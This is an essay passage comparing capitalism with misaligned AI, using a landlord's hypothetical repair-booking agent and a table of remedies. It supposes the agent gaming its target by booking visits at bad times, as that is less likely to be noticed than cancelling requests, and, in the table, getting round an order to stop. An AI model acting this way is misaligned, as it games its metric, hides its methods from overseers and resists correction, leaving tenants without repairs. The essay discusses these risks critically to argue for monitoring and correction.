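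In *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk*, the journalist Garrison Lovely answers people who say that we could just unplug a dangerous AI. He argues that by the time a model was powerful enough to threaten humanity, it would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and that unplugging the New York Stock Exchange might be easier. Blix and Glimmer trace the fear of superintelligence to the experience of capitalism. If Lovely is right, that experience is also a reason to take the fear seriously.

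### Capital does not plan

Lovely's argument points to a real similarity between capital and a misdirected AI. Both can be hard to stop even when almost nobody wants the result. For example, suppose half the capital in an industry belongs to owners who reinvest enough to grow by 10% a year, and the other half to owners who are content with 2%. After thirty years, the faster-growing owners have about 91% of the capital. The industry then looks as if it had been designed to grow, although no one decided that it should.

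The comparison with capital explains some features of the AI problem well. Harm does not require malice, since oil companies changed the climate without anyone wanting it warmer. Owners might also give agents more authority than they think wise, because a landlord who checks every booking has higher costs than a rival who doesn't.

The comparison fails where planning begins. An idealised planning agent chooses the plan a that has the highest expected score,

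Σ p(o | a) U(o)

where o is a possible outcome, p(o | a) is its probability if the agent follows the plan, and U(o) is the score it would bring. Suppose the landlord's agent could simply cancel 700 repair requests, but with a 90% chance that a manager would notice and restore them all. On average that closes 70 requests. Booking visits at bad times would close 500, with a 10% chance of discovery, for an average of 450. The agent will choose the method that is harder to notice, although nobody taught it to hide anything. (Present-day models don't literally work out such a sum, but training by reward can push them towards the same choice.)

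Capital can't do this on its own, because competition rewards methods only after they have succeeded. The foresight comes from executives, lawyers and lobbyists. Marxists have always counted on some of these people, or at least on the workers below them, to refuse orders or leak documents, which software that carries out an agent's instructions will not do.

We also know that capital pursues profit, so a tax or fine that reduces profit will influence almost any firm. But a fine on the landlord makes no difference to an agent that measures its success by closed requests, and we can't know what would deter an agent without knowing its goal. So even if Steinhoff is right that capital is becoming more independent of workers, we can't infer from this how a planning machine would behave.

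### Who owns the agent and who sets its goal

If a dangerous AI would be alienated labour, the obvious remedy is for people to take back what they made. The redescription claim therefore raises the questions of who owns AI systems, how they change people's work and who decides what they are for. These questions already matter in practice. In a passage reproduced in Working Library's *Why We Fear AI*, Blix and Glimmer argue that companies aim AI at their own employees in the name of productivity, along with automating management and reducing wages. The landlord's plumbers now take their orders from an agent, and they would have reason to care about this even if the agent booked every visit perfectly.

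Now suppose the tenants buy the building together and keep the agent. Nobody gains from a broken boiler any more, and everyone wants the flats to be warm. But they keep the old target, because counting open requests is easier than inspecting 5,000 flats. The agent still gets the same score for the same trick, because the score doesn't depend on who owns the building.

| What went wrong | Would common ownership fix it? | Technical remedy |
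|---|---|---|
| The owner saves money by putting off repairs | Yes, if the tenants really control the budget | None |
| The owner skips tests to keep up with rivals | Partly, but a cooperative may have rivals too | Faster and more reliable tests |
| The target counts closed requests, not working boilers | No, though tenants may notice sooner | A better target, such as inspections of randomly chosen flats |
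| The agent gets round an order to stop | No | Monitoring, limited access, and training to accept correction |

Publicly owned industry had trouble with targets long before AI. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev complained that Soviet factories were making the heaviest chandeliers they could, because the plan measured their output by weight. A Marxist can fairly answer that Soviet workers did not control the plan, so this was not the free association of producers Marx meant. But freely associated producers would still have to turn what they want into a goal an agent can pursue.

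Marx had good reason to think that a common plan would end the fetishism of commodities. In his theory, the power of goods over their producers consists of relations of exchange, so it disappears when those relations do. The agent's authority could disappear in a similar way if the tenants cut off its access in time, but its skill and whatever goal it had learned would remain in its parameters until somebody retrained it.

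Common ownership could still improve the agent in one respect, because the people judging its work would live in the cold flats and know things that a head office does not. A cooperative might well correct the agent's target before a distant landlord noticed a problem. This would help much less with a system that outdid everyone in science and strategy, because the members couldn't check its plans against their own experience as they can with heating.

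An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine suggests that current technology may be alienating by nature, in which case "it will not matter who owns the robots". Its evidence is mostly about social media, where people behave cruelly because they are anonymous, and might do so under any owner. This is too pessimistic about ownership of AI, because owners decide how long to test an agent, what it can access and when to switch it off. A cooperative without rivals could wait a year before connecting an agent to its booking system, but a government that had nationalised its AI companies might not wait at all if it thought another government was ahead.

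Solving the technical problem would not settle the question of ownership either. If engineers could make the original landlord's agent do exactly what the landlord intended, and the landlord intended to save money on boilers, the tenants would be just as cold as before. This time, Marx would be right that the power over them belonged to another person.
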